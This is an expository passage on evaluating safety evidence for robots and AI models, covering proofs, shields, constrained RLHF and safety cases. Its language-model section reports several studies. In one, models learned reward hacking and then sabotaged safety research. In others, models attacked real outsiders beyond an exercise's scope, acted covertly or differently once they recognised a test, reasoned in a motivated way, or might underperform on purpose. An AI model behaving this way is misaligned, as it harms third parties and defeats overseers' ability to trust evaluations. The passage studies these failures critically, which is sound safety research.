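Evidence that nothing important is missing matters more for a composite score than for a measure of a single trait. If five questionnaire items all reflect anxiety, dropping one makes little difference. But dropping heart rate from the Apgar score, or fire exits from a robot's cost function, leaves out something that the other components can't replace. Incompleteness is a common weakness, since Yu and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks test only risks that their designers had defined in advance.

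The weights also need justification. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a language model's failure rate for each kind of request by how often users make such requests. One model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. These rates are close, but the second kind of request was almost three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. By this calculation, the model would respond to a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and to a hateful or toxic one about once in 15,000. The weights should also reflect severity, because one response about self-harm may do far more damage than several insults. How much more is a value judgment that can't be derived from correlations.

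Researchers could use the composite view to excuse any disappointing result by deciding afterward that two measures that disagree concern different hazards. They can prevent this by writing down, before collecting data, which measures belong to which hazard and which should agree. If they predicted that contact force and raters' judgments of collisions would agree, and the two turn out to be unrelated, they have a measurement problem to solve before they can say anything about how safely the robot moves around people.

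## Using proofs and runtime shields as evidence

Unlike a test, a proof can cover situations that nobody has tried, provided that its assumptions hold. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, distinguishes formal, statistical and empirical evidence of safety. Formal evidence is a proof that safety follows from stated assumptions. Statistical evidence, such as a long series of episodes without failures, puts an upper bound on how often failures occur. Empirical evidence is an observed result without that bound, such as a robot colliding less often than an older model in ten trials.

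Real-world operation can be stronger evidence of safety than a proof. A proof about a mathematical model of a warehouse floor covers oil stains only if the model allows for them, while thousands of incident-free shifts on the real floor are evidence about that floor, including its stains.

### What the proofs are about

Papers on safe reinforcement learning prove results about training algorithms, individual trained networks, and systems with a shield, a component that checks a policy's actions while the policy runs.

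Proofs about training algorithms usually concern convergence. Mestres and colleagues prove that if training starts from a safe policy, with high probability the constraint function exceeds its limit by at most a certain margin after every update. The margin grows with the bias in the algorithm's estimates and shrinks as the algorithm runs more episodes per update. They also prove that training repeatedly comes close to a point where, roughly speaking, no small change to the network would improve the return without breaking the constraint. The policy at that point could still be much worse than the best safe one.

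For a large network, the number of episodes that the safety result requires before each update is about

N ≥ 2dB² ln(4d/δ) / ε²

Here d is the number of parameters in the network, B limits the size of each component of the gradient estimate, ε is the tolerated sampling error, and δ is the allowed probability of a bad estimate at each update. For a network with 100,000 parameters, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, 95% confidence over 1,000 updates requires δ = 0.00005 and about 460 million episodes per update. By comparison, ten million training steps on PointGoal1 amount to 10,000 episodes. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments meet neither this condition nor the one on step size, and that they have no tight limits on the bias of their estimates.

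The theorem may also bound a different quantity from the one in the safety claim. Mestres and colleagues want to limit the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state, but they train with a discounted cost because it works better in practice. They prove that discounting can raise the limit on this probability from p to p × κ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵏ over the steps of an episode. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, κ is about 30, so training with a target of 1% guarantees only that the probability is at most about 30%.

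Verification takes a trained network with fixed weights and computes what it can output over a range of inputs. Suppose a tiny network sets the warehouse robot's speed to max(0, 0.8x − 0.5) meters per second when a person stands x meters ahead. For every x between 1 and 1.5, the speed is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the robot brakes at 1 meter per second squared, it needs at most 0.7²/2, or about 0.25 meters, to stop. This proves that the robot can stop in time at every distance in the range, including distances that no test used. The proof doesn't cover a person who steps out half a meter ahead, or the next network that the same method produces.

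### How a shield changes an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reviews 47 works that use shields to give hard guarantees during both training and deployment. Each shield has a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if it can verify that action a is safe in situation s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

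Before allowing an action, the shield must check that the next moment is free of collisions and that every situation the action could lead to has a verified safe action of its own. The second check is needed because a robot two meters from a person may be moving too fast to stop, in which case no later action will prevent a collision. If the robot starts in a situation with a verified safe action, these checks ensure that it will have one at every step until the episode ends.

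Shields deal with unverified actions in three ways:

- **Replacement** swaps the action for a verified one, either chosen at random or supplied by a backup controller.
- **Projection** picks the verified action closest to the original, by minimizing dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1.
- **Masking** removes unverified actions before the policy chooses, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose the robot's policy would accelerate with probability 60%, hold its speed with probability 30% and brake with probability 10%, and the shield cannot verify acceleration as safe. The methods then lead to quite different behavior:

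| | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Replacement by braking | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Replacement by a random verified action | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Projection | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Masking | 0% | 75% | 25% |

All four shielded versions have the same guarantee. Projection keeps the robot closest to its original plan, but it tends to choose actions at the edge of what the shield can verify. Krasowski and colleagues found that several such choices in a row could leave very few safe actions.

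They compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five training algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. On the drone task, replacement had the highest return on average and intervened least. A penalty for each intervention improved the results further.

In the experiment by Krasowski and colleagues, none of the shielded agents violated a constraint, while the unshielded agents did so during training, even after their learning had converged. The shield's calculations assumed that disturbances such as gusts of wind stayed within a certain set, and the simulator drew its disturbances from that set. The experiment therefore shows that the software implements the theorem correctly, but it doesn't test whether the assumption would hold for a real drone.

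Krasowski and colleagues say the guarantee requires a model that covers all the relevant behavior of the real system and sensors that measure the situation within known error limits. Such models are hard to build and check for complicated machines. One standard technique, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes impractical above about four state variables, and the simulated drone has six. Researchers also often weaken the definition of "safe" so that unavoidable collisions caused by others don't count against the system. Under that definition, a warehouse robot could have a perfect safety record even if people regularly walked into it.

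When noise has no upper limit, a guarantee can only be probabilistic and last for a limited time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) uses a chance constraint that covers only a fixed number of steps. In its example, each new state is pure random noise and will eventually leave any bounded safe set. The paper's shield learns its model from data, so the guarantee also requires that, with high probability, the model's error bars contain the true behavior everywhere.

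### The diabetes shield theorem

Kwon and colleagues added a runtime shield with a learned model to their diabetes policies. Every five minutes, the policy recommends an insulin dose and a meal. A neural network forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for the doses the policy ranks highest, each combined with every meal size. The shield flags an option if the forecast falls below 80 milligrams per deciliter. Low glucose begins at 70, so this leaves a 10-point margin for forecasting errors. The shield also flags options whose forecast goes too high.

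The theorem for low glucose is short. Let G be the true glucose, Ĝ the forecast, and ε the margin. Assume that the forecast is too high by more than ε at any time in the two hours with probability at most α:

P(max(Ĝ − G) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

The shield allows an action only if Ĝ stays at or above 70 + ε. Whenever the error is within the margin, G is at least Ĝ − ε, and therefore at least 70. This happens with probability at least 1 − α, so

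P(min G ≥ 70) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is correct, but its value depends on α, which Kwon and colleagues do not measure. They set the margin at roughly twice the typical forecasting error in their main test of the network, where the root mean squared error was 4.4. In another test, with separate results for each patient group, the mean absolute error was above 10 in five of nine groups and reached 30 for children with type 1 diabetes. If those children's errors followed a normal distribution centered on zero, about 40% of forecasts would be too high by more than 10 at any given moment, so α would be at least 0.4.

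Even a measured α could mislead, because the theorem needs the error probability to be at most α in every situation, while a test gives an average over many situations. Suppose the shield checks 1,000 doses, 900 of them dangerous, and 50 forecasts (5%) are far enough off to let a dangerous dose through. If all 100 harmless doses also pass, 50 of the 150 allowed doses, or a third, are dangerous.

### From the theorem to the working shield

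The working shield also differs from the one in the theorem because it makes flagged actions less likely instead of blocking them. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of each flagged action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With a penalty of 5, an action that the policy would choose 90% of the time falls to about 6%, but one that it would choose 99.9% of the time falls only to 87%. A penalty of 15 would reduce the second action to 0.03%. The forecasts also cover only the doses the policy is most likely to choose, so penalizing those makes the unchecked doses more likely.

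Kwon and colleagues pause the forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small amounts of noise there triggered repeated, unnecessary corrections. The theorem couldn't help in that range anyway, because the forecast period includes the present and every action fails the test when glucose is below 80. But the pause leaves a patient at 75, who is only slightly above the limit, to the policy and the simulator's own rules. Below 60, a separate rule favors fast-acting carbohydrates and penalizes insulin.

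The theorem also covers only one decision, while the policy makes 24 of them in two hours. With α = 0.05 and independent errors, the chance that at least one of the 24 guarantees fails is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

This figure may be too pessimistic. The simulator requires an hour between doses, so most of those decisions cannot add insulin, and errors for one patient are probably correlated. If they are, failures will be concentrated in the patients whom the model predicts badly. Without assuming independence, a 5% limit over 24 decisions requires α to be about 0.002. Over the 2,016 decisions in a seven-day test, it requires about 0.000025.

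The shields in Krasowski and colleagues' review avoid this problem by checking that each action leaves another safe action available. The diabetes shield has no such check, so it could allow a dose after which every option is bad.

### What the shield achieved

The theorem therefore provides little evidence of how safe the shielded policies are, so the case for them depends on measurements, which are fairly good. The table shows how results changed when Kwon and colleagues switched the shield on. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose as a percentage of its mean, and an increase is bad. All changes are in percentage points.

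| Algorithm | Time in range, type 1 | Time in range, type 2 with pump | Time in range, type 2 without pump | Variability, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
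| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |

Time in range rose in 22 of 24 cases. The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract apply only to type 2 patients with a pump. For type 1, the text gives an average gain of 6.08 points, but the eight results average 4.5. The average is about 6.1 without CUP and PCPO, which didn't improve.

Variability worsened in five cases: the three in the table and two among type 2 patients with a pump, where the increases were small. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield's rescue meals raise glucose abruptly, which increases variability but prevents something worse. Their other figures fit this explanation. For PPO-Lagrangian without a pump, low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, while high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. Checking whether the extra variability occurs in the hours after rescue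 meals would test the explanation directly.

Low glucose did not disappear. Among type 1 patients, the shielded policies still had low-glucose events at rates between 4% and 10%.

A simpler shield with fixed rules, modeled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps, reduced low-glucose events for CPO in type 1 diabetes from 12.4% to 1.8%, far more than the predictive shield did. But high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 7.1%, and the overall risk index rose from 4.8 to 6.0, leaving patients worse off. Even a correct proof that this shield always suspends insulin when its rules require it would not make patients any safer.

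### Whether the policy or the shield deserves the credit

If a shield prevents the harm, the evidence supports a claim about the shielded system. It doesn't show that the training method produces safe policies. To separate the two contributions, researchers can test policies trained with and without a safety constraint, each with the shield on and off. These invented results for the warehouse robot are serious collisions per 1,000 shifts:

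| Training | Shield off | Shield on | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 40 | 1 | 30% |
| Reward and cost budget | 10 | 1 | 4% |

With the shield on, both policies look equally safe, so a paper that reported only the shielded result for its new method would credit the method with safety that the shield provides. Training with a cost budget still helps. If the shield is not working on 1% of shifts, the expected number of collisions is 1.39 for the first policy and 1.09 for the second. The second robot also interrupts its work less often.

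The four tests should use the same starting conditions and the same random events, so that differences between them come from the policy or the shield. Researchers should record the proposed action and the executed one. A shield that intervenes on 30% of steps may be preventing hundreds of collisions or stopping the robot unnecessarily. In a simulator, researchers can distinguish these cases by returning to each intervention, letting the proposed action go ahead, and checking whether harm follows.

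Kwon and colleagues report results with and without the shield for all eight algorithms, so the shield's contribution can be measured. For seven of the algorithms, the shield was active on 28% to 34% of decisions, so those policies depended on it heavily. They did not test a policy trained without a safety constraint, so their results don't show whether constrained training still helps when a shield is used. The quality of the policy still matters because the shield mostly adjusts the policy's own preferences. Even with the shield, PCPO kept patients in range less than half the time.

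A policy that trained with a shield may behave badly without one. During training, it never experienced the situations that the shield prevented, and it may have learned to rely on the shield's corrections. Suppose the robot proposes to accelerate toward a person, the shield makes it brake, and the training software records the reward for braking as the result of the proposal to accelerate. Training then does not discourage such proposals. Adding a penalty for each intervention discourages them, which may be why the penalty reduced interventions in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments.

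Their tests of finished pendulum policies give some indirect evidence about removing the shield. With most combinations of algorithm and training setup, the replacement and projection shields intervened on practically no steps over 30 episodes, so those episodes would have gone almost the same way without the shield. But when continuous PPO trained with projection and learned from the corrected actions, the shield intervened on 76% of steps. Neither kind of policy had any violations, so the violation count alone would not show which ones needed the shield. Policies that had never had a shield also had no violations in these tests, which suggests that balancing the pendulum was too easy a task to show much difference. A more direct check would be to switch the shield off in a simulator and repeat the tests on a harder task.

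Mestres and colleagues instead relied on training alone. In 2026, they transferred policies from a simulator to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. They used no shield to correct unsafe actions, so any safe behavior came from the policies and the simple controllers that carried out their commands. The humanoid had to keep its hips at least 0.4 meters high while squatting, and its hips and head at or below 0.2 meters while crawling. It respected both limits, while policies trained with ordinary PPO did not. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

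It's less clear that the safe behavior is due to the new algorithm or its theorem. In simulation, ordinary PPO with a penalty for unsafe behavior was about as safe and performed about as well on the squatting task, once the researchers had found a suitable penalty weight. The new method's advantage is that it avoids the search for that weight. The account of the hardware experiments doesn't give the number of trials, so it shows that these robots can behave safely but not how often they fail to.

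## Judging claims about language models trained with reinforcement learning

In the simulators described so far, programmers wrote the cost as a few lines of code, such as one point for each time step of contact. Nobody has written a rule like that for text. A language model can do harm through bad medical advice, an insult or a faulty program, and recognizing the harm takes judgment. Developers still train language models by reinforcement learning and claim that the training makes them safe.

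For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. An episode may be one reply in a chat or hours of work by an agent, a model that runs programs, edits files and searches the web to complete a task.

Evidence about language models is harder to interpret. Safety scores come from people's ratings or from a second model trained to imitate them. No program generates every request that users might make, so researchers have no defined population to sample and must partly extrapolate from the requests they test. A language model may also detect that it is being tested, because its training text includes a great deal about AI tests. And a developer usually trains a large model only once. By the formula for clean records, one safe training run is consistent with up to 95% of runs being unsafe, so most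 results for language models support claims about a particular model much better than claims about a method.

### A learned cost under a familiar constraint

An early approach kept the CMDP but replaced the hand-written cost with a learned one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then trains the language model to earn high rewards from it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the next stage of training as solving the same constrained problem as in the robot tasks, using the learned reward and cost. Dai and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian. The whole cost is applied at the last token of the response, and an extra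 term penalizes the language model for drifting far from its starting version.

The cost model learns from comparisons and from safe-or-unsafe labels, like the one in Li and colleagues' robot experiments. The labels fix the zero point, so a harmful response should have a positive cost and a harmless one a negative cost. Negative costs create a problem that the simulators did not have, because extra caution on harmless prompts can offset harm elsewhere. If 90 responses have a cost of −2 each and another 10 have a cost of 18 each, the average is zero, which meets a budget of zero even though one response in ten is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) proposes counting only the positive part of each cost, max(c, 0). An average of zero then requires practically every response to be harmless, at least in the cost model's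 estimate.

The weak point in inferring safety from a score is that the score only estimates harm. *BeaverTails* (2023) compared the language model Alpaca-7B before and after Safe RLHF and found lower harm scores on prompts written to provoke harmful answers. But those scores came from a learned cost model, and the training had aimed to lower a score of the same kind. If a cost model underrates the harm of dangerous instructions that are polite and well organized, training will favor such answers and the scores will still improve. New ratings from people who don't know which version wrote each answer could expose the error.

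Later work has mostly changed the constraint or how it is enforced. Chittepu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, object that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Their method limits the probability of returning a model that violates it, much as Thomas and colleagues limit the probability of choosing a worse policy. The guarantee covers only the learned cost, so a model can meet the limit and still be harmful if the cost model misjudges harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors: RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the choice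 of tokens as the model writes. A good result therefore supports a claim about the model together with the added component, as it does with a shield.

### From chat answers to long tasks

A model that gives harmless answers in a chat may still misbehave when it works as an agent. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task, for instance by passing a program's automatic checks without making the program work. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety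 research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

The researchers then added RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. Afterward the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Someone who had run only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had solved the problem. Good behavior in chats didn't carry over to agentic tasks because, during safety training, a model that behaved well only in chats would have earned the same reward as one that behaved well everywhere. Similarly, in CoinRun's training levels, going to the coin earned the same reward as going to the end of the level.

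Anthropic's researchers reported this failure themselves and found three remedies. They could prevent the cheating, give the model safety training on more varied situations, or tell it during training that the cheating was acceptable. With the last remedy, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehavior.

The researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks on which the tricks worked, so the 12% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces a model that sabotages research. The evidence about safety training is stronger because it comes from testing the same model before and after that training, on both chats and agentic tasks. Differences in size or general ability between two models therefore cannot explain the result.

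A similar gap between answers and actions appeared in Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it cybersecurity exercises on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious of these, an attempt to get malicious code into an outside developer's software. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

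Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run without internet access. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, a summary replaces it. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world's responses. The researchers also asked the model directly about the developer and the limits of the exercise.

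With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 31%. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked when they answered that an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

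Mythos 5 could therefore have scored well on a safety questionnaire in the same situation where it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this. Anthropic could test the idea by giving the questions and the tasks to copies of the model saved before and after safety training. If the answers improved much more than the actions, the explanation would be right.

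### Recognizing the test

Even a test of long tasks can mislead if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen and colleagues (September 2025). To reduce "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, they trained models to reason about written principles against such behavior before acting. They then used 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training tasks. For OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

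The models often wrote in their reasoning that a task might be a test of alignment, that is, of whether the model acts as its developers intend. The researchers intervened on that reasoning and found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common, while unawareness made them more common. They therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the drop in covert actions.

A simple formula shows how much awareness could explain:

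measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Here a is the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, r₁ is the rate of covert actions in those runs, and r₀ is the rate in the others. Suppose the model never acts covertly when it recognizes a test, so r₁ is zero. If training had changed only recognition, the trained model would have to recognize at least 97% of the tests to bring the rate from 13% down to 0.4%. That is a lot to require, so training probably did change how the model behaves. But the true improvement could be much smaller than the measured one. If training lowered r₀ to 2% and the model recognized 80% of the tests, the measured rate would also be 0.4%. Covert actions would then occur at a rate of 2% in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognize, which is five times the rate in the evaluation.

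The same question arises about the models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to test whether the July incident was isolated. In each, the model has an authorized target and a summary of its earlier failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded whether the model then attacked an outsider instead.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
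|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
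| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked. They were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to identify the scenario as an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from recognizing the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment.

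According to the formula, test recognition alone could explain the low attack rates only if it were almost perfect. If Opus 5 attacked as often as Mythos 5 whenever it failed to recognize a test, it would have to recognize about 98% of the tests to reach a rate of 1%, and Mythos 5.1 would have to recognize 99.5%. Some real improvement is therefore likely, but calculating how much requires a good measure of recognition.

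Such a measure is hard to obtain, and two methods of measuring the same property can give very different results. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterward what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified one. The written reasoning may omit things that affect the model's behavior, while the question may prompt an idea that the model didn't have during the task. If the researchers asked the question after every run, then at least 5% of runs included both an attack and a correct answer, because 60% included an attack and 45% included a correct answer. In that case, either recognizing the test doesn't always prevent an attack, or the model sometimes recognized the test only when asked.

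A model may also think that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its alignment. This can bias the result the other way, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more often than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Astra's attack rate of 32% may therefore overestimate its rate in real use.

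The attacks still matter even though the model described its targets as simulated, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people during the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. One was that the developer must be an AI program because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human developers also use. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model tested. Honest confusion would probably also produce some invalid arguments that the developer was real, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favors conclusions that let it carry on with the task.

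To test whether a newer model behaves better because of its training or because it recognizes tests, researchers can give it and the older model two versions of the same scenario, one easy to recognize as a test and the other realistic. Suppose the newer model attacks in 1% of the obvious tests. The same rate in the realistic ones would be strong evidence against recognition as the explanation, while a rate of 30% would mean that the obvious tests had greatly exaggerated the improvement. The researchers would also have to show that the model has trouble telling the realistic version from real use, for example by asking it to sort records of the two. If it does no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to explain its behavior. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports test runs that models could not reliably tell from real deployment data, so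 this standard is attainable for at least some tasks.

The conclusion that a method produces safe behavior is harder to reach when the test has to include an unusual event. In April 2026, UK AISI tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution in interpreting the results, partly because models increasingly recognize evaluations.

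The scenarios also depend on the program that produces them. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to simulate the world for every model, including Opus 5 itself. Repeating some scenarios with another developer's simulator would show whether the ranking depends on the simulator. This is a reasonable concern given the effects of shared test formats that Desai and colleagues found.

### Unable or unwilling

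GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never developed and tested an attack on an outsider. GPT-5.5 sometimes did, and when it went no further, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 resembles the incompetent robot that never gets near people. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had attack rates of 7% and 32%. The rate also rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its record and might have had a higher rate in longer runs.

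Limited ability can't easily explain why the later Anthropic models attacked so rarely, because their reasoning mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm. They may still have held back because they recognized the test. Limited ability is the more likely explanation for GPT-5.5.

The same distinction is central to a dispute about a much broader claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess for July 2026 was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from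 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

For a decision about the models of July 2026, the reason for the low risk may not matter. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, the company can use it whether or not its training succeeded. But the conclusion does not extend to a more capable model. The probability of harm is roughly

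P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic in 1 of every 10,000 long tasks, and one in a million attempts succeeds. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 in 10 billion per task. If the next model makes attempts equally often but one in a hundred succeeds, the probability is 1 in a million, or 10,000 times as high, even though the model's alignment is no worse. A claim that training made a model safe is about how often it attempts catastrophe, and a low probability of catastrophe is no evidence about that if attempts almost never succeed.

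Besides its argument about capability, Anthropic's report claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the kinds of misalignment most likely to exist. The company can therefore reply that harm would require several failures at once. That reply depends on the evidence for each claim, and METR found the evidence about alignment inadequate. METR also judged, from examples that the public version omits, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

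The evidence about capability depends on the assumption that models do their best when tested. A model that deliberately did badly would appear less dangerous than it is. Anthropic argues in its report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but it lists that possibility as a limitation, along with sudden changes in larger models and models recognizing tests more often than the company believes. Recognizing a test could therefore distort measurements of a model's ability as well as its behavior.

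To tell whether a model is unable or unwilling to carry out a harmful task, researchers can first openly instruct it to do so in an isolated environment. They can then compare models only on tasks that all of them can complete. A model that succeeds in 80% of attempts when told to attack, but never attacks during an ordinary assignment, provides much better evidence of restraint than one that never carries out an attack in either case. The same check is useful before and after safety training, because training that made a model worse at programming in general could also lower its attack rate.

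Another option is to rerun GPT-5.5's scenarios without the practical barriers to an attack. This would directly test Järviniemi and colleagues' suggestion that the models that mostly cited such barriers might attack more often if attacking were easier. If GPT-5.5's attack rate rose from zero to 30%, the original zero would have reflected how hard the attack was. If the rate stayed at zero, limited ability would no longer explain it, but the researchers would still have to check whether GPT-5.5 had recognized the test.

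## Writing the safety argument and reviewing it

A warehouse owner may accept every measurement of a robot's behavior and still not know whether to let it onto her floor. The decision inference is the step from those measurements to that choice, and engineers in hazardous industries set out the reasoning for it in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a British defense standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one operating environment. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to a reactor fire at Windscale, and the offshore oil and railway industries followed after their own disasters. The argument should be more detailed for systems that are more critical, novel and uncertain.

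### The parts of a safety case

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) builds a safety case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context defines the terms: a design document specifies the pump, the user's guide specifies routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. Each known hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection) has a sub-claim below the top claim. Engineers keep dividing the sub-claims until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test result.

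Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines a common format, with rectangles for claims, circles for evidence and ovals for assumptions, which are statements deliberately left unsupported. It warns that drawing an argument this way does not show that the argument is true.

A defeater is a specific reason why part of the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report of a collision that the claim rules out. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a simulator's failure to detect fast collisions. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if correct, might not support the conclusion. In SCSC's example,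 someone infers from a car's speed of 80 miles per hour that the driver is breaking the speed limit, but the car is on a private road. Similarly, a robot's collision count may be accurate but low only because simulated people step aside.

Hawkins recommends looking for defeaters after adding each level to the argument, not just at the end. For the pump, one defeater is that the list of hazards omits allergic reactions, which earlier pumps caused. The response is to add the hazard and a new sub-claim. Another defeater is that patients may not follow the user's guide. Answering that requires training records and audits, which will not exist until people use the pump, so part of the safety case has to remain open after the pump goes on sale.

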